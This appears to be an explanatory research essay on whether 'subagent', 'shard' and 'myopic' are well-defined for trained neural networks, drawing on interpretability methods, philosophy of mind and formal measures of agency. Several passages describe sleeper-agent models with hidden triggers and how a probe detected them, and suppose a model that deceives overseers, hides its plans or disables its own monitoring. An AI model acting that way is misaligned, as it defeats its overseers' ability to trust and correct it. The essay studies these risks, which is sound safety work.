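# Whether "subagent", "shard" and "myopic" are well-defined when applied to trained neural networks

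## What would make these words well-defined for a trained network?

"Subagent", "shard" and "myopic" are terms from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Researchers apply them to trained neural networks, often when arguing about whether a network is dangerous. All three are used to talk about agents, which are things that want something and act to get it. A trained network is, on the face of it, a long list of numbers with a procedure for multiplying them, and it is an open question whether the words apply to it in any definite way.

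Researchers call part of a larger system a subagent when they describe that part as an agent with its own preferences. In a company, for example, the sales department might want low prices and the finance department high ones, and the company's prices depend on how they resolve the disagreement.

In shard theory, a shard is a set of computations that becomes active in certain contexts, steers behaviour, and grew stronger because similar behaviour earned reward in the past. Udell and Noosphere89 give roughly this definition in their Alignment Forum entry on shard theory. For example, someone who reaches for the biscuit tin on entering the kitchen, but hardly thinks of biscuits anywhere else, has something like a biscuit shard.

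A myopic system is in some sense indifferent to the future. The sense varies because writers apply the word to a network's training, goal, computation or behaviour.

"Subagent" also has a software meaning. In the documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic uses the word for a specialised assistant that takes over a side task, works in its own context window (the text available to the model) and returns only a summary. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its Codex tool, describes a similar arrangement, in which Codex starts several agents in parallel and collects their results. Such subagents clearly exist, since a user can list the ones that are running and stop one of them. By default, a Claude Code subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that started it, so two of them may share every weight, and the boundary between them lies in the software around the network.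 From here on, this report uses "subagent" only in the alignment sense, which concerns parts inside a single network.

### Networks and training

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. Each run from input to output, called a forward pass, uses numbers called weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, and computes intermediate numbers called activations, which depend on the input. In a simple layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

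Most language models use a design called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, describe these vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it:

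h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention step, which moves information between positions, and m(l) is the output of a block that transforms each position separately. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can remove one, replace it or add a new one.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start at random values, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. For a language model the loss is usually high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

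θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, uses a score in place of a known right answer. The network produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Neither method writes a goal or a preference into the network directly. Developers, as Barez and colleagues put it, "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

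### Agents, preferences and utility

In decision theory, an agent is something that chooses actions based on their possible outcomes. A utility function u represents the agent's preferences between outcomes by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Such a function exists only if the preferences are consistent, so someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea does not have one. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility, Σ P(o|a)·u(o), which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes o, each multiplied by its probability given the action. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella does this informally by weighing the chance of getting soaked against the nuisance of carrying it.

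None of these definitions refers to weights or activations. The theory assumes an agent and describes how it should choose. Anyone who calls a trained network, or part of one, an agent therefore has to connect the definitions to the network by specifying what the agent's actions are, which outcomes it has preferences over, and how an observer could determine both.

Some safety arguments depend on these words applying to real networks. One argument says that a myopic model would not deceive its overseers, because deception makes a model do worse now for a later benefit, and a myopic model gives no weight to what comes later. Another says that a model's values are many shards, each active in its own contexts, so no single goal will take over its behaviour. Either argument may be sound for an imaginary agent that has the property in question. Applying it to a real network requires the further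 premise that the network has the property, and that premise fails if the word is not well-defined for networks. If every network counts as a bundle of shards, then dangerous networks do too, and the description gives no reason to trust any of them. Similarly, a researcher might show that training was myopic, in the sense that each update took account only of the immediate loss, and then conclude that the finished network is myopic in the different sense of placing no value on the future.

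### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small, usually linear model that a researcher trains to read information from a network's activations. To look for grammatical category, for instance, the researcher runs the network on many sentences, records the activations at one layer, labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier does well on new words, information about grammatical category is available at that layer.

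If a probe can decode a property from a network's activations, it does not follow that the network uses that property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. The activations also carry the identity of the word, which correlates with its category, so the probe may be recognising words and getting the category as a by-product. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that information can be available in a network without being causally used. Larger probes make the problem worse, because a flexible enough probe can compute the property itself from whatever it receives. Barez and colleagues report a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model of interest. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent,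 because a probe may miss information that is present, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes.

A probe can detect "sleeper agent" behavior accurately without explaining how the model produces it. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as an indication that the year is 2024. In work from 2024 that Barez and colleagues review, MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They then scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along that direction. The scores separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input outscored a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time. The proposed explanation is that the two groups of activations lie so far apart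 that many directions would separate them. The detector is useful, but it gives no reason to think that the model's behavior depends on an internal "danger" variable.

To learn what a network uses, a researcher has to change something inside it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that overwrites some activations in one run with activations stored from a run on a different input, then checks how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher stores the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation, at one layer and position, replaced by the stored one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two runs.

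Patching can also test a probe. The researcher swaps only the component of the activation that lies along the probe's direction w, or erases that component altogether:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If behaviour shifts as predicted after an erasure, that is some evidence that the network relies on what the probe reads, although the erasure can also damage other information. If behaviour doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the output measure or the way the input is corrupted could change how a patching result is interpreted.

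Steering adds a vector to a model's activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) builds the vector from two contrasting prompts, such as an affectionate one and a hostile one. It subtracts the hostile prompt's activations at a chosen layer (h₋) from the affectionate prompt's (h₊), multiplies the difference by a coefficient c that sets the strength, and adds the result to the activations h during a new run, giving h + c(h₊ − h₋). If the text becomes affectionate, the direction influences behaviour, but it may not be the model's only or main representation of affection. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that although a single direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse a request, other structures that matter for refusal may remain unidentified.

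### Five requirements

There is no accepted test for when words like "subagent", "shard" and "myopic" apply to a trained network. The five requirements below are a provisional test of whether these three words are well-defined.

1. Procedure. Someone who has the weights and a set of inputs can follow stated steps and reach a verdict on whether the word applies, and to what.
2. Exclusion. Some networks, or some parts of networks, fail. A definition that every network satisfies is trivial, and meeting it is no information about any of them.
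3. Agreement. Different reasonable procedures give the same verdict on the same network.
4. Intervention. Changing the supposed thing changes behaviour in the way the description predicts.
5. Prediction. The description gets behaviour right on inputs that played no part in arriving at it.

Philosophers have proposed comparable conditions for the word "represents". *Representation in large language models* requires that information be present in the activations and that later layers be able to exploit it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires information and use, and also that the state be capable of misrepresenting its object. Barez and colleagues judge explanations of networks by their attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Stability overlaps with the agreement condition, and causal validity with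 the intervention condition. But their framework evaluates explanations of a behaviour that the researcher has already specified. With "shard" or "myopic", the specification itself is in doubt, which is why procedure and exclusion are needed as separate conditions.

The term "curve detector" uncontroversially meets these requirements when applied to certain units in InceptionV1, an image classifier whose units researchers have studied one at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a family of units that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten of them and studies one of these, 3b:379, at length.

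The procedure is to draw curves of known orientation and radius, feed them to the network and record how strongly the unit fires. Some drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for ordinary images. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. The labels separated cleanly when the unit fired strongly, but less cleanly when it fired weakly. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attributed the rest to noisy images and to their own labelling, which had missed some subtle curves.

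Many units do not count as curve detectors. Olah and colleagues exclude units that respond to straight lines or sharp corners, and units that use curves to detect a larger shape such as a spiral. Another unit, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and no single description covers it. Unit 4a:406 is a borderline case. It looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it fires for the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle, and *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that classifying it takes a judgement call. A term can still be well-defined with a few borderline cases, as long as there are clear cases on either side. But it matters whether the term excludes only some units or also some whole networks. The researchers found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, so saying that a vision model contains one tells us almost nothing, while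 saying that a particular unit is one is a substantial claim. "This network contains subagents" could turn out to be uninformative for the same reason.

Different methods all indicate that InceptionV1 represents curves, but they differ on how many components do so. The image that most excites one of the network's curve-detecting units is a curve. The photographs that excite the unit also contain curves, and the weights that feed into it can be read as a method for detecting them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few out of many learned features, and found additional curve detectors in the gaps between the known orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both the units and the autoencoder features are fragments of one continuous structure that represents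 orientation, and that a single block of dimensions covers all of it. This difference matters little for curves, but it would matter more for "subagent" and "shard", because the claim that a model has many of either depends on how they are counted.

On intervention, Olah and colleagues argue from the weights that later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors in the expected way. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a more direct test on a scene-classifying network. Removing 4 of the 512 units in one layer cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all scene classes barely moved, from 53.3% to 52.6%. To meet the requirement, an intervention must have a large effect where the description predicts one and almost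 none elsewhere, as it did here. Few results are this clear. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour) typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour, so requiring perfect control would rule out nearly everything.

Describing these units as curve detectors also predicted their behavior well, though not completely. When the researchers rotated an image that excited one curve unit, that unit gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation began to fire. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights by hand, following their account of how the detectors work, and its units approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. But tiny changes to a drawn curve could also change a unit's activation by several standard deviations, which no one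 would expect from the description "detects curves".

A researcher can draw curves of known radius without knowing anything about neural networks, then use them as an independent check on a curve-detecting unit. Nobody can draw a preference or a lack of concern for the future, so a definition of "subagent" or "myopic" has to specify which inputs would reveal the property and what response to expect. It also has to specify whether the intervention requirement applies, because someone who uses "myopic" only to summarise what a model does hasn't named a part of the network to intervene on.

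## Must the words name a part of the network, or only predict its behaviour?

Someone who calls a language model myopic may be making a descriptive claim or a mechanistic one. A descriptive claim summarises what the model does, and it is correct if it predicts the model's behaviour. Researchers can test it using only the model's inputs and outputs. A mechanistic claim uses the word to name a part or process inside the network that causes the behaviour, and it is wrong if the network has no such part or process. Testing this requires patching or some other way of changing what happens inside the network.

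"Subagent" and "shard" sound mechanistic because their definitions mention parts and computations, but a researcher might use them only to predict behaviour. Saying that a model has a cautious shard and a helpful shard could mean only that it acts cautiously in some contexts and helpfully in others. People often talk about themselves this way. Someone who says "part of me wants to stay in bed" is predicting that they will be slow to get up, and a brain scan that found no such part wouldn't prove them wrong.

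### The case for prediction

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) is the best-known defence of the descriptive reading. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck, because they will see it coming and won't want it to hit them. Predicting the same movement from the photons and neurotransmitters involved would be hopeless.

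Dennett argues that these beliefs and desires can be more than a convenient fiction. He counts a pattern in data as real if the data has a description shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has found that description. His example is a grid of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If they form five black bars with a few stray dots, it is much shorter to give the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. As the number of stray dots grows, so does the list of exceptions, until using the rule no longer makes the description shorter.

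He extends this to agents with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell is on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, stays as it is if exactly two were, and is otherwise off. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer from around 10 trillion of these cells and run a chess program on it. An observer who knows only the rule for cells can predict the grid perfectly, but has to update trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who recognises a chess player can work out white's best move instead. This prediction will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work.

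Similarly, someone with a trained network's weights can compute exactly what it will do on a given input and still have little idea of what it tends to do. If "it wants to finish the task" predicts the network's outputs accurately and with little computation, then on this account the want is real, even if no structure in the weights corresponds to it. Dennett points out that a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Training could likewise produce a network that behaves as though it followed a rule but doesn't store that rule anywhere.

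He also argues that beliefs understood this way can be causes. A sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The best predictor of the difference is what passers-by come to believe when they read the sign, and the colour of the lettering predicts much less. Changing the belief changes the behaviour, which is the usual test for a cause.

This standard may be too easy to meet. An observer with an elaborate enough dictionary for translating a system's states into beliefs and moves could read almost any pattern into almost anything, as happened when Sutter and colleagues matched a randomly initialised network to a causal model. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion that also considers how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern in the full sense, a short program can interpret it that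 way. A translation that needs a huge lookup table would fail, because the pattern would come from the table.

### Why safety work asks for more

Safety arguments are mostly about situations that nobody has tested. Two models can give the same outputs on every test and differ on an untested input, as a harmless model and a sleeper agent do when the trigger appears. "Harmless" compresses the test results equally well for both. A defender of the descriptive reading can correctly say that the word was false of the sleeper agent, since it goes on to mispredict the model's behaviour, but this doesn't help a developer who has to decide, before the misprediction happens, whether to release the model.

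One of Dennett's examples shows that more tests may not solve the problem. Brown and Jones each attribute beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their accounts agree on most points, and both predict her behaviour well over the long run while allowing for some errors. But they disagree about whether she will take her own life. Suppose Brown predicts that she will, and she does. Dennett argues that this needn't make Brown's interpretation better overall, since Jones can treat the case as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. There may be no further fact about which interpretation captures her real beliefs.

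Suppose two evaluators study a model. One describes it as myopic with occasional lapses, and the other as patient and good at hiding its plans. Both descriptions fit nearly all of its outputs, but they lead to different predictions about whether it would disable its own monitoring if it had the chance. A safety researcher can't treat that difference as noise, because it matters more than all the agreement. Dennett concedes that a closer look at the details just before Ella acted would have favoured Brown. But to get those details, an observer has to give up the intentional stance and examine how the system works. This concession is a large part of the case for the mechanistic reading.

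The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a strong version of that reading for human minds. As Dennett describes it, beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. If trained networks were like this, a researcher could find a tidy internal cause of their noisy behaviour.

But a messy process can produce a regular pattern. Dennett generated a second set of dot grids by scattering black dots around five positions, then repeatedly choosing a small window at random and turning every dot in it to the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step drew a bar. Someone who inferred from the picture that some component drew the bars would be wrong. An observer could make the same mistake about a model that behaves as though two subagents were competing inside it.

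### A network with no separate beliefs

On the mechanistic reading, the word may turn out to refer to nothing. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that this could happen to "belief", a term from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. They argued that if human memory works like certain connectionist models, which are neural networks used to model the mind, then beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. They took no position on whether memory does work that way.

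According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology assumes that beliefs and desires are separate states, that each has a meaning, and that each can cause behaviour. They call this propositional modularity. On this view, a person can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. In another example, Alice wants to send some email from her office and also wants to talk to her research assistant there. Either desire could cause her to go, but folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which one did so today, and that the other may have played no part.

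They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions about animals, 10 of them true ("Dogs have fur") and 6 false ("Fish have legs"). It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, that makes 68 connection weights, plus a constant for each of the five hidden and output units. They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, half for the animal and half for the attribute. They trained the network by gradient descent until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also classified some new propositions correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

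Network A has in one sense stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores that proposition in particular. Every judgement uses many weights, and each weight contributes to many judgements. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a role in a particular judgement, although we can ask that about Alice's desires.

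Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same propositions as Network A plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the new proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others with slightly different training sets. Ramsey and colleagues argue that these networks do not form a kind when described by their units and weights, because they share no feature at that level that would support a general law about them.

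Claims that one shard was active while another was dormant, or that one subagent prevailed over another that might have won, have the same form as the claim about Alice. If a network resembles Network A in the relevant way, there may be no fact about which shard was responsible for an output. This argument applies less to "myopic", because a network can lack concern for the future without having a separate part that stores that lack.

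Ramsey and colleagues answered three versions of the objection that their networks do have separate states after all:

- The states could be hidden. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the addresses could delete that sentence alone. They conceded that a network might contain a hidden code like this, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to the critic to show that it was likely.
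- The belief could be the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the proposition goes in. They replied that such a pattern lasts only while the network is processing that input, and a network has only one at a time, whereas people hold many beliefs for years without thinking about them.
- The belief could be the network's disposition to produce that pattern. Dispositions do last, but they depend on the same weights as one another, so one can't be at work while another is idle.

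The first concession matters more now than it did in 1990, because much interpretability research is a search for hidden codes of this kind. The reply about activity patterns also applies to some of that research, because probes and steering vectors work on activations, which exist only while the network is running. A dormant shard would have to exist in the weights, so a direction in activation space that influences behaviour is not by itself a shard.

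The published replies mostly dispute what folk psychology is committed to. Bogdan (1993), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, denies that folk psychology assumes any definite architecture of the mind, and regards it as a practice for sharing information about other people. On that view, the absence of separate states in a network does not undermine talk of beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues that failing to vindicate an everyday theory is different from showing it to be false. For example, quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary talk of tables and chairs, but tables and chairs still exist.

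Both replies are reasonable defences of "belief", a word people used for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of the brain. They defend "shard" less well, because researchers defined it as a set of computations. Someone could keep the word only as a summary of behaviour, but they would lose the main reason to expect that summary to hold in new situations, which was that the same computations would still be there.

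Network A is also very small. Its four hidden units can't include one for each of 16 propositions, so some sharing was inevitable. Larger networks have more units, and the curve detectors in InceptionV1 show that training sometimes produces units with a fairly specific function. We therefore have to check each network to find out how separable its parts are. But the 1990 argument does show that good behaviour on a task, even with correct generalisation to new cases, doesn't establish that the parts are separate.

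### Scoring a system as an agent

"Subagent" also depends on the word "agent", which has never had a settled meaning in computing. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the disagreement back to Wooldridge and Jennings, who distinguished a weak and a strong notion of agency in 1995. The weak notion covers systems that act autonomously, respond to their surroundings and take initiative, and the strong notion adds beliefs and intentions. Several groups have since tried to define agency with a calculation instead of a list of properties.

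Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a comparison of probabilities. A device, in their sense, is a system described directly by which output it gives for which input. An agent is a system described by a goal that it pursues, with occasional mistakes. An observer watches a sequence of inputs x and outputs y, and works out how probable the outputs would be under a weighted mixture of device descriptions, M_d, and under a weighted mixture of agent descriptions, M_g. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

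P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x))

A falling stone scores badly as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

They tested the formula on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the candidate goals. The candidate devices determined each move based on the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. Each score in the table is the negative log-probability of the triangle's moves, so a lower score means a better explanation.

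| Behaviour of the triangle | Score as device | Score as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the gap of about 6.9 makes the agent description more than 900 times as probable as the device description. For the triangle that changed balloons, the classification depends on which kinds of agent are considered. Its agent score is 30.3 with a mixture that lets agents switch goals along the way. When Orseau and colleagues allowed only fixed goals, the score rose to 92.1, which is worse than the device score, so the same path was classified as a device instead of an agent.

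The weights given to the candidates also matter. One standard choice weights every possible program only by its length. A device program can then include an interpreter for goals, so describing any agent as a device adds at most a fixed length, and the difference between the two descriptions shrinks. If the weights also penalise slow programs, Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent, and they suggest doubling the penalty on complicated goals to compensate.

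The test can classify a network as an agent even if it does no planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. This network picks good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a high score is evidence that the goal-based description is shorter, but only weak evidence that the network contains a goal.

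MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function U than by guessing uniformly. Assuming perfect pursuit would exclude clumsy agents, so they consider every level of success that is achievable on U. For each level they take the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that reaches it while being as random as possible otherwise. The score uses whichever of these policies, written π*, predicts the real policy π best:

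MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-predicting policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Guessing gives log ½, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends on whether performance on U, good or bad, could be an accident. A system that can't affect U scores zero.

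When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search over a class of candidates. The class has to leave some functions out, or every deterministic system will count as perfectly goal-directed and the measure will fail the exclusion requirement. This is because, for any policy that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, we can define a utility function that gives 1 for doing exactly that and 0 for anything else. The policy is the unique best one for this function, so it gets the maximum score.

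Both of these measures depend only on what the system does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a system can pass such tests by accident. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

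Their test requires experiments. In another mouse example, the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice on the floor sometimes makes the mouse slip and end up on the wrong side. The experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this. If it starts going left, it has adapted. To identify the mouse's goal, the experimenter changes the setup so that getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the correct decisions and goals, but under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can alter every relationship in the model at will.

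Most trained networks fail this test. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning will generally not be an agent once training has ended, because its weights no longer change when the effects of its actions do. The training process and the policy together do count as an agent, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They treat thermostats similarly. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat works as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one.

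A language model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed too, but a user can tell it in the prompt that its actions now have different effects, and it may choose differently as a result. One modeller could count the prompt as an ordinary input and conclude that the model hasn't adapted, because its rule from inputs to outputs hasn't changed. Another could count the prompt as the way the model learns about the change, much as the mouse learns from repeated trials, and conclude that it has adapted.

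### Choosing a boundary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that choices like this are unavoidable. Whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, which is a set of commitments an observer makes before applying any test. One commitment is where the system ends and its environment begins, and nearly every agent allows several plausible boundaries. The thermostat, considered with and without its designers, shows how much the boundary can matter. Another commitment is which variables to use in the causal model. In some cases, the system counts as an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another.

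A word can depend on a frame and still be well-defined. A train passenger's speed, for example, is real even though it differs depending on whether we measure it relative to the track or the seat. Dennett reports that the philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar point about interpreting people. Two different interpretations may be like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. The two scales are compatible because a rule converts one into the other and both make the same predictions. Brown and Jones have no such rule, and they make different predictions about Ella. To use "agent" safely, researchers have to state their frame and check whether other reasonable frames lead to the same expectations about behaviour.

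For a whole network, some of the frame is fairly natural. Text goes in and text comes out, so the outputs are an obvious choice for the actions. All three tests could in principle also apply to a group of units inside the network, with incoming activations as its observations, outgoing activations as its actions, and the rest of the network as part of its environment. MacDermott and colleagues define their measure for arbitrary variables in a causal model, so this extension is easy to write down. But someone has to choose the group and decide what its goals could be about, and neither choice is obvious. The goals could be about the activations of later layers, the final text, or something in the world that the text affects. Orseau and colleagues assume that the system is already clearly identified, which is the point in dispute for a subagent.

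Trying every possible group of units would not solve this problem, because a single layer of 512 units has more than 10^154 possible groups. If a researcher could search even a small fraction of them, some would probably look goal-directed on the test inputs by coincidence. The highest score would mean little until the same group, with the same goal, also predicted behaviour on inputs not used in the search.

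## What is a subagent in theory, and can every network be divided into them?

To test whether part of a network is an agent, someone must first pick out the part. Some theorists try to avoid this step by starting with the behaviour of the whole system and working out which subagents could produce it. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, does this for systems with gaps in their preferences.

### A committee where everyone has a veto

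Wentworth's example is a system that chooses between pizzas. It will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with pepperoni, mushroom or both, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. It won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

No ordinary utility function over pizzas describes this system. If pepperoni had a higher utility than mushroom, the system would give up mushroom to get it. If the two had equal utilities, the system would be indifferent, and would swap back and forth whenever swapping was free. Preferences with gaps like this are incomplete, but they aren't obviously irrational. A trader could make money from someone with circular preferences by charging a little for each swap until they had their original pizza back, but couldn't do this to the system.

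A committee of two would behave in the same way if one member cared only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom:

| Pizza | Utility for pepperoni member | Utility for mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap only if some member gains and nobody loses. It will therefore trade cheese for anything else, and either topping for both. The pepperoni member vetoes any swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse.

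Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The construction places each option on a graph with one axis per member, so that the system prefers B to A exactly when B is at least as high as A on every axis and higher on at least one. The smallest number of axes that works is called the order dimension of the preferences, and it is finite if there are finitely many options. The order dimension is two for the pizza system and one for a system with an ordinary utility function.

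The method also covers preferences that depend on how a system reached its current state. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits "New York" into two states, one for each route. The traveller can't move directly between these states, which leaves a gap that a committee can represent. Wentworth applies the same idea to financial markets. A market's response to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, and the traders will never collectively agree to redistribute it.

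The observed swaps do not determine which subagents make up the committee. We can replace the pepperoni member with one that ranks the pizzas, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, pepperoni and both, and replace the mushroom member with one that ranks them as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom and both. Each member now likes both toppings, but the new committee accepts and vetoes exactly the same swaps as before. The two committees differ in what each subagent values, and observing more swaps between these pizzas would not show which committee is the right one.

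### What the committee model tells us about the parts

One commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that the requirement of unanimity was doing all the work, and the subagents none. Changing the voting rule shows why. Suppose three members rank drinks as follows:

- tea, coffee, water
- coffee, water, tea
- water, tea, coffee

If they vote by majority, they prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, each by two votes to one. So a group whose members each have consistent preferences can produce a cycle, which is impossible for a committee that requires unanimity. The commenter suspected that subagents with no fixed voting rule could represent any pattern of preferences. If so, "this system is made of subagents" would be trivial as a description of behaviour, and would be informative only as a claim about what happens inside the system.

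With the unanimity rule, the model excludes systems that cycle through the same states. But this depends on what the modeller counts as part of a system's state. If the state includes the number of swaps made so far, no system can return to an earlier state, so there are no cycles. Wentworth adds hidden state only where the system's preferences depend on the route it took to its current state, and the definition needs some restriction of this kind to exclude anything.

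Another reader took the committee to be a descriptive model, not a mechanistic one. On this reading, Wentworth showed that we can treat a system with incomplete preferences as if it were a committee, but not that the system has other properties of committees, such as members that negotiate. A system could also refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom because it lacks information about them, or because comparing them would take too much computation.

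Wentworth went further when discussing people. He imagined a future AI that scans a human brain and calculates the preferences in it, and he bet that it would be more likely to find several optimisers negotiating with one another than a single one. This is a prediction about mechanism, and the committee theorem alone doesn't support it. In the discussion, a defender of the prediction argued that most random changes to a design that merely behaves like a committee would introduce wasteful cycles, whereas a design built from subagents can change its members and still avoid them. On this argument, evolution should improve the second kind of design more easily. The same might be true of gradient descent, but the argument is a conjecture about which designs are easy to reach, and it would need evidence from actual networks.

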